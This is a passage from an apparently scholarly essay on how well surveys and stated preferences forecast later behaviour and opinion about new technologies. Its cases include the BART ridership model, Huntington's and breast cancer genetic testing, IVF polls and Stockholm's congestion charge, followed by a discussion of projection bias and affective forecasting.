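The model overpredicted walking to BART by a factor of twelve, and its total for BART was nearly double the actual share. Train then removed walking to BART from the options, dropped the four people who had chosen it, and recalculated. The new prediction for the rest of BART was 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%. McFadden's account reports these numbers, and the shares for cars, carpools and buses in his table also match Train's second calculation. The famous result therefore leaves out the part of the forecast that failed. With that part included, the model was still only slightly closer than the official forecast of 15%.

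The match to a tenth of a point was also partly luck. If four people were 0.63% of the sample, the sample had about 635 commuters, of whom only about 43 rode BART. With so few riders, chance alone could easily move the actual share by two points in either direction.

McFadden says that "to some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons", because his team had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. Train looked for the causes of the error and first suspected the IIA assumption, since BART and the buses are both public transport. The ordinary logit overpredicted total transit use by 37%. Two nested models, which allowed for this similarity, overpredicted it by 35% and 22%, so even the better one removed less than half of the error.

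He found two better explanations. His team had assumed that walking to BART was like walking to a bus in every respect they hadn't measured, but the later data showed that people liked walking to BART significantly less. The team had also calculated walking times from a computer model of the 1980 bus network, which included lines that didn't exist in 1975, so bus stops looked closer than they were.

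Even so, the second calculation did well for commuters who reached BART by bus or car. One reason is that although BART was new, commuters had been trading off fares, waiting times and minutes on board for years. They also seem to have weighed these attributes for BART much as they did for existing options. Train tested whether people valued walking, waiting, transfers or time on board differently for BART than for buses and found no significant difference, although with so few BART riders he could have missed one. The team also had a reasonable idea of which existing option each kind of BART trip resembled. Driving to a BART station is quite like driving to a bus stop, for example, and the forecast failed for trips that did not resemble an existing option in this way.

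The weights also came from what commuters did, not what they told an interviewer. The BART forecast is therefore evidence that choices can predict other choices, but only indirect evidence about stated values. But McFadden thinks well-designed hypothetical questions have since made forecasts for unfamiliar products much better, because they show how people perceive the product.

Forecasts for other railways were less successful. Voulgaris (2019) describes a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of all ten federally funded rail projects then operating in the United States. Forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%. McFadden's methods were available to forecasters by then, but ACCESS Magazine notes that few later forecasts came close. This raises the question of whether some planners wanted optimistic numbers.

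Use of home sensors would be harder to forecast than BART ridership, because families know what $15 a month is worth to them, but few have had to weigh a care company's access to their father's movements against other things they value.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason, now known as the Lucas critique, to distrust forecasts from relationships fitted to past data. Such a relationship often reflects how people responded to the conditions of the time. When a policy changes those conditions, people respond differently, and the relationship no longer holds.

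Lucas was criticising large statistical models of the economy. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern economists call the Phillips curve. According to the models, a government could keep unemployment down for good by tolerating more inflation. But suppose the pattern arose because inflation took people by surprise. A firm that saw its prices rise thought demand for its own product had gone up, and hired more workers. If the government then made high inflation its policy, firms and workers would come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, so the extra jobs would disappear while the inflation remained.

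The usual remedy is to base the model on things the policy won't change, such as people's tastes. The weight people put on a minute of walking is closer to a taste than the share of commuters who take the bus, which is one reason to prefer McFadden's approach to projecting past ridership. But Train's model takes the number of cars per driver in each household as given. A household that moves near a station may sell its second car, and then it will use the train more than the model predicts. This caused little error in Train's test because his sample came from after BART opened, but someone forecasting in 1972 would have had to guess how many cars households would own.

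The same thing could happen to a forecast about sensors. A model fitted to data from before they go on sale would treat Marta's early finish from work as a fixed feature of daily visits, although her employer lets her leave early because there is no alternative. Lucas's argument is a reason to check which numbers in a model reflect other people's decisions. It can't be used to estimate how much those numbers will shift, and sometimes the shifts will be too small to matter.

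### How an offer can make people worse off

So far we have assumed that adding a new option leaves the old ones as good as they were. Some philosophers deny this. Gerald Dworkin's 1982 paper "Is More Choice Better than Less?" counts responsibility among the drawbacks of having a choice, since other people can blame us for what we chose but not for what we couldn't help. J. David Velleman develops the idea in his 1992 essay "Against the Right to Die."

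Velleman borrows his starting point from Dworkin and from the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed that having an option can hurt a negotiator. A union leader whose members would never accept a pay cut is in a strong position, because management knows he can't offer one. Velleman's other example is a night cashier who would rather not be able to open the safe. If he could, robbers would have a reason to threaten him. He would be right to open it at gunpoint, but he could still wish he had never had the combination.

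An offer can harm someone even if it involves no threat. If you invite someone to dinner, he can come or decline, but he can no longer stay away without declining, as he does on every other evening. If that was his best option, and he would rather come than decline, he will rationally accept and be worse off than if you hadn't asked. Asking him beforehand whether he would like an invitation usually puts him in the same position.

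Velleman applies this to euthanasia. He assumes that patients never make mistakes about their own good, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone choosing badly. Ordinarily, people treat a patient's survival as a given. Once doctors formally offer him euthanasia, others will see his survival as his own doing and can ask him to justify it. Velleman thinks people are right to care about being able to justify their choices, because it is part of what makes others take them seriously. It matters especially to the very ill, who may have little left except their relationships. The patient also knows that his care takes his family's money and effort, and he may assume they have thought about that even if nobody mentions it. He could reasonably conclude that he is better off accepting euthanasia, although he would have been best off if it had never been offered.

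Velleman does not oppose euthanasia in every case, and he accepts that some patients will welcome the option. But he thinks no general rule can separate them from the patients whom the offer itself would harm.

### The case of prenatal testing

Prenatal testing is a useful test case for these arguments because a technology created the choice. Green's 2013 course notes, *Dworkin on Choice*, discuss Dworkin's use of the example. Parents used to find out at birth that a child had Down's syndrome. With a prenatal test and legal abortion, having the child becomes partly their decision, and they have to weigh the child's interests, their family's interests and their sense of what sort of people they are. Green's students added that parents would face social pressure in both directions, and that society might feel less obliged to help with a child whom the parents had "chosen" to have. *From Brute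 Luck to Option Luck?* describes prenatal genetic diagnosis as shifting the boundary between chance and choice, on which much of ordinary morality depends.

There is good evidence that such decisions are painful. McDonough (2024), in *The Ethics of Prenatal Genetic Testing*, interviewed the bioethicist Vardit Ravitsky, who at forty learned from a screening test that her child had a 1-in-40 chance of Down syndrome. She had to decide whether to risk a miscarriage to find out for certain, and despite excellent counselling she found it "an excruciating experience". Levitt (2014), in *Empowered by choice*, cites American research in which choosing between undesirable options caused stress, and people were more satisfied when someone else chose for them.

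But this shows that deciding is hard, which is a different complaint from Velleman's. Ravitsky's dilemma would have been just as real if nobody else had known about it. Cleveland Clinic's *Expanded prenatal DNA testing has arrived in the form of a double-edged sword* offers better evidence for Velleman's point. It reports research finding that pregnant women want to be reassured that going without testing is acceptable, a reassurance nobody needed before there was a test to refuse. Andre, Fleck and Tomlinson, in *On Being Genetically "Irresponsible"*, observe that people increasingly call it irresponsible for parents who know of a serious genetic risk not to use the available technology. They think the charge is often unwarranted, because a fair judgement depends on each family's situation. Velleman's argument doesn't require the charge to be fair, because parents who expect it already have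 to justify their choice.

This evidence supports the claim that refusing a test is different from living before the test existed. It does not show that prenatal testing has made parents worse off overall. The women in the Cleveland Clinic research also wanted to understand the tests' benefits and risks, and a family that can prepare for a child's condition may gain a great deal.

A new option can also hurt people by changing how others behave. Course notes from Pomona College mention the suggestion that birth control and abortion reduced the pressure on men to marry by making pregnancy look like the woman's own decision. This could have hurt women who would never have used either, although the notes treat the effect on women's welfare as an open question.

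### Can a rational chooser lose from an extra option?

Most economists would reply that a person who doesn't want the new option can ignore it. The same reply appears in Pomona College's *Can it be worse to have more choices?*, where students have to judge whether it defeats Velleman. It has a simple proof. Let *A* be the old option set, *n* the new option and *u* the person's utility. Then

max *u*(*x*) over *A* and *n* together ≥ max *u*(*x*) over *A*

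because everything in *A* is still available. The best item on a longer list can't be worse than the best item on a shorter one.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that *u* gives every old option the same value as before. In Velleman's examples, the new option changes the value of an old one. After a year with the sensors, Marta scored daily visits at 13, the sensors at 11 and a care home at 10. Suppose that by then most families have sensors, and her brother and her employer keep asking why she needs to leave work early every day. If having to explain herself lowers the value of visits by 3 points, to 10, she keeps the sensors. That is the right choice at 11, but she is 2 points worse off than if she could visit without explaining.

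An economist can accept all of this by describing the options more finely. "Visiting when there is no alternative" and "visiting after turning down the sensors" are then separate options, and the arrival of sensors replaces the first with the second. The theorem still holds, but it no longer settles whether sensors are good for Marta, because their arrival does more than add an option. It seems too strong to say that a rational person wouldn't care what her brother thinks, particularly for people who depend on others for care.

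Adding a term to the logit formula and leaving the others unchanged can therefore underestimate how many people will adopt a technology, since those who decline it may become worse off as it spreads. This also makes the sales figures harder to interpret. Marta appears in them as a customer who prefers sensors to visits. The council asked residents whether they would want sensors in their own family, but not whether they wanted sensors to be on sale at all, and a person can answer yes to one question and no to the other without contradicting themselves.

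## Cases where answers were compared with what happened later

Marta's town is a made-up example, but for a few real technologies we know both what people said beforehand and what they later did or thought. One of the longest records comes from genetic testing for Huntington's disease.

### Testing for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that gradually destroys control of movement, thought and mood. Symptoms usually begin in midlife, and there is no cure. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene. Since 1986, laboratories have been able to tell many of these people whether they are likely to have the gene before symptoms appear.

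In 1987, researchers surveyed 131 people at 50% risk of Huntington's disease. Of these, 96% wanted a predictive test to be available and 66% said they would use it. In *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016) used records from all 23 UK testing centres to estimate that 17.4% of people at 50% risk took the test between 1994 and 2014.

In Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019), the psychiatrist Karen Anderson recalls that in 1993 "we anticipated that many people at risk would want to be tested". But she says that only 10 to 15% of people who know they are at risk have been tested.

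### How researchers calculate uptake

The formula looks simple:

Uptake (%) = *T* / *D* × 100

*T* is the number of tests on adults at 50% risk. It is about 8,400, including Baig and colleagues' estimates for centres that missed a year. *D* is the number of adults who were at 50% risk at any time during the period. Nobody has a list of them, so researchers estimate *D* from the number of people who are already ill.

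The calculation, in rounded figures, starts with the UK's 45 million or so adults in 1994. At 12.3 cases per 100,000, about 5,500 of them had the disease. Australian researchers had found 4.2 people at 50% risk for every person with symptoms, which gives about 23,000 people at risk at the start. More people join this group as their parents fall ill. Patients live for about 18.8 years after symptoms begin, so about one patient in 19 is new each year. Over 21 years, these new cases add about 26,000 people at risk, bringing the total to about 49,000. The 8,400 tests equal about 17% of that total.

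Leaving out the people who joined later would have put uptake at about 37%. Several earlier studies made this mistake, which is one reason published figures range from 5% to 44.7%. The highest figure comes from Slovenia, where researchers also counted tests on people at lower risk and divided by the number of at-risk people they had identified.

Baig and colleagues give a margin of error for uptake of 16.9 to 18.0%, but this range assumes that their figures for the disease are correct. With other plausible values for how common it is and how many people are at risk per patient, uptake could be from 13.7% to 26.8%.

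### Why 66% and 17.4% are not strictly comparable

The 66% comes from people who were willing to answer questions about testing. The 17.4% is a share of everyone at risk, including people who don't know that a relative has the disease and so can't ask for a test. Including them probably explains only a little of the gap, since Anderson's figure of 10 to 15% covers people who do know. Some people who said they would take the test may also still do so, and 6% of those who took it in the UK were over 60.

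The test also changed. In 1987, laboratories could not look at the gene directly and had to track genetic markers near it. Wexler, who directed Columbia University's testing programme, explains in *The Tiresias complex* (1992) that this usually required blood from many relatives and left a 2 to 4% chance that the markers would mislead. Some people told her that these drawbacks put them off. She thought demand might well rise once there was a direct test, which arrived in 1993.

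Testing did rise, but not for long. UK centres carried out an average of 535 tests a year on adults at 50% risk from 1994 to 1998, and 362 a year after that. Wexler had also seen why a more reliable test might be unwelcome. While the test was unreliable, people who did not want to know had a respectable scientific excuse for refusing it. With a reliable test, their only reason for refusing would be that they preferred not to know, and some might feel compelled to go ahead. Velleman similarly argues that an offer can leave people having to justify themselves when they did not have to before.

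None of these differences seems large enough to close the gap. Even the highest UK estimate, 26.8%, is well under half of 66%.

### Why people declined, and whether "no" meant no

In *The choice not to undergo genetic testing for Huntington disease* (2019), Anderson, Eberly and colleagues asked 733 people why they had decided against the test. Two-thirds cited the lack of an effective cure or treatment, and two-thirds said they would not be able to unlearn the result. About 60% were not concerned about how long or burdensome the testing process was. Baig and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, including stigma, the financial consequences of a bad result and difficulty getting to a clinic.

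Both of the main reasons already applied in 1987. There was no cure then either, and people could already know that they wouldn't be able to unlearn the result. So it is hard to explain the gap by new information about the test, and we don't need to assume that people's values changed. More likely, the people who said "yes" never had a firm plan to take the test. Myers (2004), in *Huntington’s Disease Genetics*, reports that even in his own programme, about a third of the people who came did not return for the second visit, when staff draw the blood.

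"No" answers may be more dependable. *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study* (Langston, Johnston and colleagues, 2008), a plan for research on a bone disease, states that of the people who did not intend to take the Huntington's test, none went on to take it. It concludes that intentions "can very accurately identify those who will definitely not take a test". It gives no reference for the claim, but the preceding sentence cites a 1993 paper by Quaid and Morris on reluctance to be tested, which is presumably the source.

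The claim that stated values can be extrapolated to technologies that change people's options is false as a general rule. *Factors related to genetic testing in adults at risk for Huntington disease* describes a study of 1,001 people at risk who had not taken the test and had no plans to. During the study, 104 of them changed their minds and took it.

People who said they would not take the test were therefore right about 90% of the time. That figure is high partly because few people take the test, whatever they say. Predicting "no" for every person at risk in the UK would have been right about 83% of the time.

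We can combine these figures to estimate how many of the people who said yes took the test. If 10% of the 34% who did not say yes took it anyway, they would account for 3.4 of the 17.4 percentage points. The other 14 points would come from the 66% who said yes, which means about one in five of them took the test. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different groups of people.

### A smaller gap for breast cancer

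Intentions seem to have predicted uptake much better for breast cancer genetic testing. Ropka, Wenzel and colleagues (2006) reviewed 40 studies in *Uptake rates for breast cancer genetic testing*. On average, 66% of participants said they would take a test or showed interest in one, and 59% took it in studies of real decisions.

One plausible reason is that the result is more useful. A woman who learns that she carries a harmful mutation can have extra screening or preventive surgery, while a person with the Huntington's gene can do little except plan. If so, the usefulness of an answer about testing depends a lot on what people can do with the result.

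But the two averages mostly describe different people. Of the 40 studies, 25 asked about hypothetical decisions, 14 recorded real ones and only one did both. Uptake ranged from 20 to 96% in the hypothetical studies and from 25 to 96% in the real ones, and Ropka and colleagues think that methods, including how researchers recruited participants, explain much of the variation. Studies that recruit people who have already come to a clinic will find high uptake. In Myers's programme, up to two-thirds of those seen could have gone on to take the Huntington's test, although by his estimate only 5 to 7% of American adults at risk had taken it. Even the Huntington's forecast might have looked accurate if uptake had been measured only among clinic visitors.

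### In vitro fertilisation: did disgust turn into approval?

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and placing the embryo in the womb. Writers often use it to show how quickly people get over their moral objections to a technology. They usually start with a 1969 Harris poll in which, as commonly retold, most Americans thought that making babies this way was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first "test-tube baby", was born in England in July 1978, and within two weeks most Americans were in favour of IVF.

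*The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) describes a Gallup poll of 2,684 American adults taken on 4–7 August 1978. Of those polled, 60% favoured in vitro fertilization and 28% opposed it, while 53% said they would use it themselves if they wanted a child and could not have one otherwise.

The two polls asked different questions. One asked a religious question, whether the act was against God's will, and people could answer yes without feeling disgust or wanting to stop an infertile couple from trying it. Gallup asked whether people opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would let couples have a child they could not otherwise have, which reminded everyone of the benefit just before they answered. The difference between the two results therefore can't be treated as a change in values.

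On the opposing reading, most people never objected to helping infertile couples, and the birth of an IVF baby in England settled a factual worry about whether the procedure could produce a normal child. Doctors had disagreed about this before the birth, and 93% of Americans had heard of it when Gallup polled them. Someone who opposed IVF in 1969 because she feared for the child and favoured it in 1978 could have had the same values throughout, just as Marta's values stayed the same when she learned that the sensors had no cameras.

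Deciding between these readings would require asking the same question before and after the birth. Australian pollsters came closest to doing this. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports 14 national polls that asked whether people approved of IVF for married couples who can't have children. Approval was 77% in 1981 and 86% in 2001, with a dip of about eight points in 1982 that may have followed bad publicity about discarded embryos. Approval averaged 74.8% in the polls from mid-1982 to 1997 and 85.6% in those from 2000 and 2001. The odds of approval (those who approved divided by those who didn't) therefore doubled, from about 3 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

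The rise is real, but it started from a large majority. Australia already had IVF pregnancies when the polls began, so the polls didn't measure opinion before the technology arrived.

Opinion moved further on less conventional uses. Between 1993 and 2000, approval of donor sperm use rose from 18% to 38% for single women and from 7% to 31% for lesbian women. Approval of donating spare embryos to other couples rose from 45% in 1982 to 65% in 1993. Disapproval stayed at 30% while the undecided share fell from 25% to 5%, so the net gain came from undecided people rather than opponents.

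The polls on surrogacy show how much wording can matter. In 1982, 32% thought a woman should be allowed to carry another couple's embryo and give them the baby. The question did not mention payment. In 1993 the pollsters asked separately about commercial and altruistic surrogacy, and 30% approved of the first and 53% of the second. Approval either barely changed or rose by 21 points, depending on which 1993 figure is compared with the 1982 one.

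Gallup's 53% is a forecast of use, but the number of IVF babies can't test it because most couples don't need IVF. By the early 2000s, nearly 2% of babies born in Australia came from IVF, which is compatible with almost any level of willingness to use it. A proper check would follow couples who could not conceive and count how many tried IVF, allowing for those who could not afford it.

### Hypothetical bias

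Researchers can test stated willingness to pay without waiting years for an outcome. They can ask one group what it would pay for something and make another group actually pay. The ratio of the stated amount to the actual amount measures hypothetical bias. If the first group says it would pay $27 on average and the second pays $20, the ratio is 1.35.

List and Gallet's 2001 meta-analysis of 29 experimental studies found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covered 28 studies that asked for real and hypothetical amounts in the same way. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real amounts was only 1.35, though the mean was about 2.6.

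The mean is much higher because a few of the ratios are very large. Take five invented studies with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 8. Their median is 1.35, but the last study alone raises the mean to 2.65. In the real data, the ratios ran from slightly below 1 to about 25. The typical gap is modest, but a researcher can't simply divide a new survey's result by 1.35, because she can't tell whether her survey is typical.

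Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named an amount, which supports the NOAA panel's preference for a yes-or-no vote. They also found weak evidence of more bias for public goods than for private ones. Both results depended on the statistical model they used.

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the gap between hypothetical and real choices. One is "cheap talk", which means telling people before they answer that respondents in such surveys tend to exaggerate. In experiments Cummings and Taylor published in 1999, a long warning of this kind brought hypothetical votes into line with real ones. List then tried it in an auction of sports cards, where it worked for ordinary collectors but not for experienced dealers.

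Asking people how sure they are seems to make their answers more reliable. Blumenschein and colleagues (2008) offered a diabetes management service to one group of patients for real money and asked other groups whether they would buy it. Far more people said they would buy the service than bought it when the offer was real. When the researchers counted only those who were "definitely sure", the hypothetical answers came close to the real purchases. A "cheap talk" script, which warns people that they tend to overstate what they would buy, made little difference. The same follow-up question might have helped in surveys about testing for Huntington's disease, where many people probably meant that they would like to have the choice.

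All of these experiments use goods that already exist, and the two groups usually answer at about the same time. The experiments therefore test whether an answer matches what a person would do now, but they can't show whether it will still hold after eight years or after the person has lived with the product. A correction that removes hypothetical bias would make the council's survey a better guide to what residents would pay for sensors today, but the council wanted to know whether their answers would hold later.

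### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006, Stockholm began a trial of charging drivers who crossed into or out of the inner city. The trial ended in July, and residents voted in September on whether to bring the charge back. The Stockholm case is a better test of approval than the IVF case because pollsters had asked about the charge before it began and kept asking afterwards.

*The Stockholm Congestion Charges* (2014), by the transport economist Jonas Eliasson, collects the polls on what share of people would vote for a permanent charge, excluding those with no opinion.

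| When | Support |
|---|---|
| Late 2005, before the trial | 36% |
| Spring 2006, during the trial | 52% |
| September 2006, referendum | 53% |
| Late 2007, after the charge returned | about two-thirds |
| 2011 | about 70% |

Support rose by about 16 points within a few months of the start. Traffic across the boundary had fallen by about a fifth and queues were shorter, so people were now judging effects they could see. A 2005 poll would have been a poor guide to opinion in 2006 and a worse one to opinion in 2011.

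Other things changed besides people's experience of the charge. A new government brought it back in 2007 and put the revenue towards roads, which may have won over some drivers, and political parties stopped fighting about it. The charge also affected people outside the city. Several surrounding municipalities held their own referendums, and most of their voters rejected the charge, although many of them had lived through the same trial.

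The traffic forecasts did much better than the early polls of approval. In *Accuracy of Congestion Pricing Forecasts*, Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2013) compared the planners' predictions with what happened. The model, built on how people had travelled in the past, predicted the fall in traffic well enough for planners to design the scheme correctly, but it badly underestimated how much the queues would shrink. Like the BART forecast at its best, it dealt with trade-offs commuters already knew well.

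### Which answers held up

| What people were asked about | What they said | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a Huntington's test | 66% would | 17.4% did in the UK | Far too high |
| Using a breast cancer gene test | 66% would | 59% did, mostly in other studies | Slightly too high |
| Paying for a good | Typically 1.35 times the real amount | – | Too high, with a very wide spread |
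| Approving of IVF in Australia | 77% in 1981 | 86% in 2001 | Somewhat too low |
| Approving of Stockholm's charge | 36% before the trial | 53% in the referendum, about 70% later | Far too low |

People overstated what they would do or pay themselves, and understated what they would later approve of. A planner therefore can't correct both errors by assuming that survey answers are generally too optimistic or too pessimistic.

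It makes some sense that the two would differ. Saying yes to a test or a payment is easy, but following through means spending money or giving up peace of mind. Someone who approves of a policy never has to follow through, and once the policy is in place she may find that her fears about it were exaggerated. Still, five rows are very few, and the IVF row has no data from before the technology existed. I don't expect approval to rise for a device that turns out to work badly.

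The record offers Marta's council limited help. Most residents said they did not want sensors in their own family. The best evidence on whether such refusals last is the Huntington's study, in which 90% of those who said no did not change their minds. But when that study ended, there was still no treatment to offer alongside the Huntington's test. Sensors will probably get cheaper, better and more common among the residents' neighbours, and each of these changes would give residents a reason to reconsider that people in the Huntington's study did not have.

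### Are the famous failures a biased sample?

These cases are well known partly because the results were surprising. Few people outside the field would cite a survey in which 66% said they would take a test and 60% later did. Ropka and colleagues' review of breast cancer testing is much less well known than the Huntington's figures, although it covers far more studies.

Success can attract attention too, as it did for the BART forecast. So the well-known cases are probably either unusually good or unusually bad, rather than all unusually bad.

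A more serious problem for approval is that we can see what people think of a technology after living with it only if somebody introduces it, and strong opposition can prevent that. In 2005, about three-quarters of voters in Edinburgh rejected a congestion charge. The city never tried one, so nobody knows whether its residents would have come to support it, as Stockholm's did. The rises in approval for Stockholm's charge and for IVF therefore come from cases where opposition was too weak to stop the technology, and they don't show whether approval would have risen where opponents won.

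Nobody can therefore use these cases to calculate how often stated intentions or opinions fail. To do that, researchers would have to pick technologies before knowing how they turn out, record people's answers, and follow the same people whatever happens. Even in breast cancer testing, where there was plenty of interest and a clear outcome to count, only one of the 40 studies that Ropka and colleagues found recorded both hypothetical and real decisions.

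## Why people misjudge conditions they have not lived in

The town council asked residents about life with a device none of them had lived with. Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast, and have found that people get them wrong in fairly regular ways. Some of these errors may help explain why support for Stockholm's congestion charge rose once drivers were paying it. They explain less about Huntington's testing, where many of the people who said they would take the test probably never had a firm plan to.

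### How healthy people rate illness

In 1978, Sackett and Torrance compared how patients and other people rated life on long-term dialysis. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), people who were not patients expected a quality of life of 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own at 0.56. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) review many such results in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* and conclude that people underestimate how much they will adapt to major changes in their lives.

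Comparing two groups can mislead, since the patients who answer surveys may be the ones who are coping. Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel instead followed the same people over time. They asked patients waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year later, with and without a new kidney, then asked them to rate it once the year had passed. Patients who had received a kidney rated their quality of life lower than they had predicted, while those who did not receive one rated it higher. So patients had overestimated how much either outcome would affect them. Families may make the same mistake about sensors, whether they expect them to end their worries or to spoil everything.

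Researchers disagree about why patients rate their lives higher than other people expect. One possibility is that the two groups use the scale differently. A patient who answers 0.8 may mean "good, for someone on dialysis", so the numbers could differ even if nobody has made a bad forecast. Baron and colleagues tested this by making the scales more precise, and the gap grew. Another possibility is that people exaggerate the importance of whatever a question draws their attention to. A healthy person asked about dialysis may think of the machine and forget that patients still watch television and see their friends. But when Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson prompted people in various ways to think about the rest of a patient's life, they rated that life lower, further from what patients report. Getting people to think carefully about how patients adapt did sometimes bring their estimates closer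 to the patients' own.

This is decent evidence that failing to foresee adaptation accounts for part of the gap, but it doesn't rule out a real difference in values. A man on dialysis may have got used to being tired, or he may have stopped caring about travel and started caring more about afternoons with his grandchildren. In the second case, a healthy person who answers 0.39 may be judging dialysis correctly by her own present values. Researchers could try to distinguish the two cases by asking patients what they would give up to be well. Someone who had only got used to dialysis would presumably still give up a good deal, and more than someone who no longer wanted what it prevents.

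### Projection bias

Loewenstein and colleagues think people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. They call this projection bias, because people project their current tastes onto their future selves. The simplest version of their model is

*ũ*(*c*, *s* | *s*′) = (1 − *α*) *u*(*c*, *s*) + *α* *u*(*c*, *s*′)

Here *c* is what the person will consume or experience. Her present state is *s*′ and her future state is *s*, where a "state" is anything that affects her tastes, such as hunger, mood or habit. The right side contains the value *c* will really have for her in the future state and the value it has for her now. Her prediction, on the left, lies between the two. If *α* is 0 she predicts perfectly, and if *α* is 1 she assumes that her tastes won't change.

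An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen allows rough estimates of *α*. They asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some workers chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The snack would also arrive at one of these times. The table gives the share who picked something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar.

| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
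|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Among people choosing for a time when they would be in the same state, 78% of those who were hungry and 26% of those who were full picked the unhealthy snack. Suppose these shares reflect what people really want in each state. Then 26% of hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full should have picked the unhealthy snack, but 42% did, which gives *α* = (42 − 26) / (78 − 26) ≈ 0.31. Among full people choosing for an afternoon when they would be hungry, 78% should have picked it, but 56% did, which gives *α* = (78 − 56) / (78 − 26) ≈ 0.42. These values of *α* are only illustrative, because the formula concerns how much a person values something and the percentages are shares of a group. People made this error even though they had experienced hunger and fullness every day.

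The same calculation shows how underestimating a change in preferences can lead to a wrong choice. When Marta bought the sensors, she scored them at 10 and daily visits at 8. A year later, after she had noticed how much she missed her father's company, she scored the sensors at 11 and visits at 13. If her *α* had been 0.4, she would have predicted 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 8 = 11.0 for visits and 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 10 = 10.6 for sensors, so she would have foreseen that she would want to go back to visiting. With an *α* of 0.6, she would have predicted 10.0 for visits and 10.4 for sensors, so she would have known that she would miss him somewhat but still expected to be content with the sensors.

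Ownership changes tastes too. In an experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, people given a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. When the researchers offered a reward for accurate guesses, the people without mugs guessed that owners would want $4.39. If the same is true of sensors, residents who have never had them will underestimate how reluctant they would be to give them up.

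Projection bias can also raise sales. When people have only one chance to buy, some may be too keen and others not keen enough, and these errors roughly cancel across many people. But most products stay on sale, and buying is easier than getting rid of a purchase. Loewenstein and colleagues show that people then tend to buy too much, because one day of strong feeling is enough to lead to a purchase. Marta, for example, would be most likely to order sensors the evening after her father fell.

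The model fails if people are wrong about the direction of the change. Loewenstein and colleagues know of one possible example, noise. People seem to expect to get used to it, but if anything they become more irritated. A sensor that gives frequent false alarms could easily be another.

### Do people think they have finished changing?

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people underestimate how much their values will change. If they are right, the council cannot rely on people's own predictions to set a margin of error for its survey. The researchers recruited more than 19,000 adults, most of them through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten of Schwartz's values, such as security and hedonism. Half then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the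 other half as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds reported for the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. The difference was smaller among older participants but still present in those over 50.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected that the study compared two different quantities. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a psychologist's blog post, illustrates his point. Suppose your extraversion score is 50 out of 100 and you expect it to move by 15 points, but you don't know in which direction. Your best single guess is (35 + 65) / 2 = 50. The researchers would record that you predicted no change, even though you expected a 15-point change. People looking back know which way they moved, so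 they report the full 15.

Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to, and the difference remained. They also asked 7,130 people whether their best friend, favourite food and three other preferences were the same as ten years earlier, or would be the same ten years later. But a similar problem can arise with yes-or-no answers. Someone who thinks each of the five has a 40% chance of changing will correctly answer "the same" every time, even though they expect two to change. The participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to two categories for clarity. Using the full scale reduces the standardised effect from 0.19 to 0.06.

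Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, complains that Quoidbach and colleagues never followed anyone to see how much they changed. For personality, they did compare their results with a separate American study that had measured people twice, about ten years apart. Real change was much closer to the change people reported than to the change people predicted. They made no such check for values. Jarrett also criticises their last experiment, in which one group would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while another would pay only $80 to see, next week, the band that had been their favourite ten years ago. The second group knew things that the first could not, such as whether the band's later albums were any good.

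In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) asked 155 American students to predict their personality and values a year ahead, and 203 students about to graduate to predict theirs four months ahead. They then followed both groups over those periods. Both groups changed more than they had predicted. Some of this is probably noise, since people answer the same questionnaire slightly differently on different days even when they haven't changed. The other main result was that people predicted more improvement than occurred. Noise explains this poorly, because it should lower ratings about as often as it raises them. In the first group, students whose personality ratings fell over the year, by 12 points out of 100 on average, had predicted a rise of about 4.

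Results for life satisfaction are more mixed. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) used a survey that asked 2,390 American adults how satisfied they expected to be in ten years, then asked nine years later how satisfied they were. On a scale from 0 to 10, people predicted an average change of 0.82 points, up or down, and the actual average was 0.97. Quoidbach and colleagues count this gap as the illusion. But only 36% of people expected too little change, while 38% were about right and 26% expected too much. People in their thirties to fifties tended to expect too much improvement, and those over 70 too much decline.

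People probably underestimate how much they will change, but by less than the original paper suggested, and with many exceptions. People's tendency to expect that they will change for the better may matter more to the council. Residents are unlikely to predict that they will care less about privacy if they would think worse of themselves for it.

### The experience machine

Status quo bias is the tendency to favour the current state of affairs because it is current. It can distort people's answers about new technology even when they predict their feelings accurately. Philosophers have studied this bias using a hypothetical technology.

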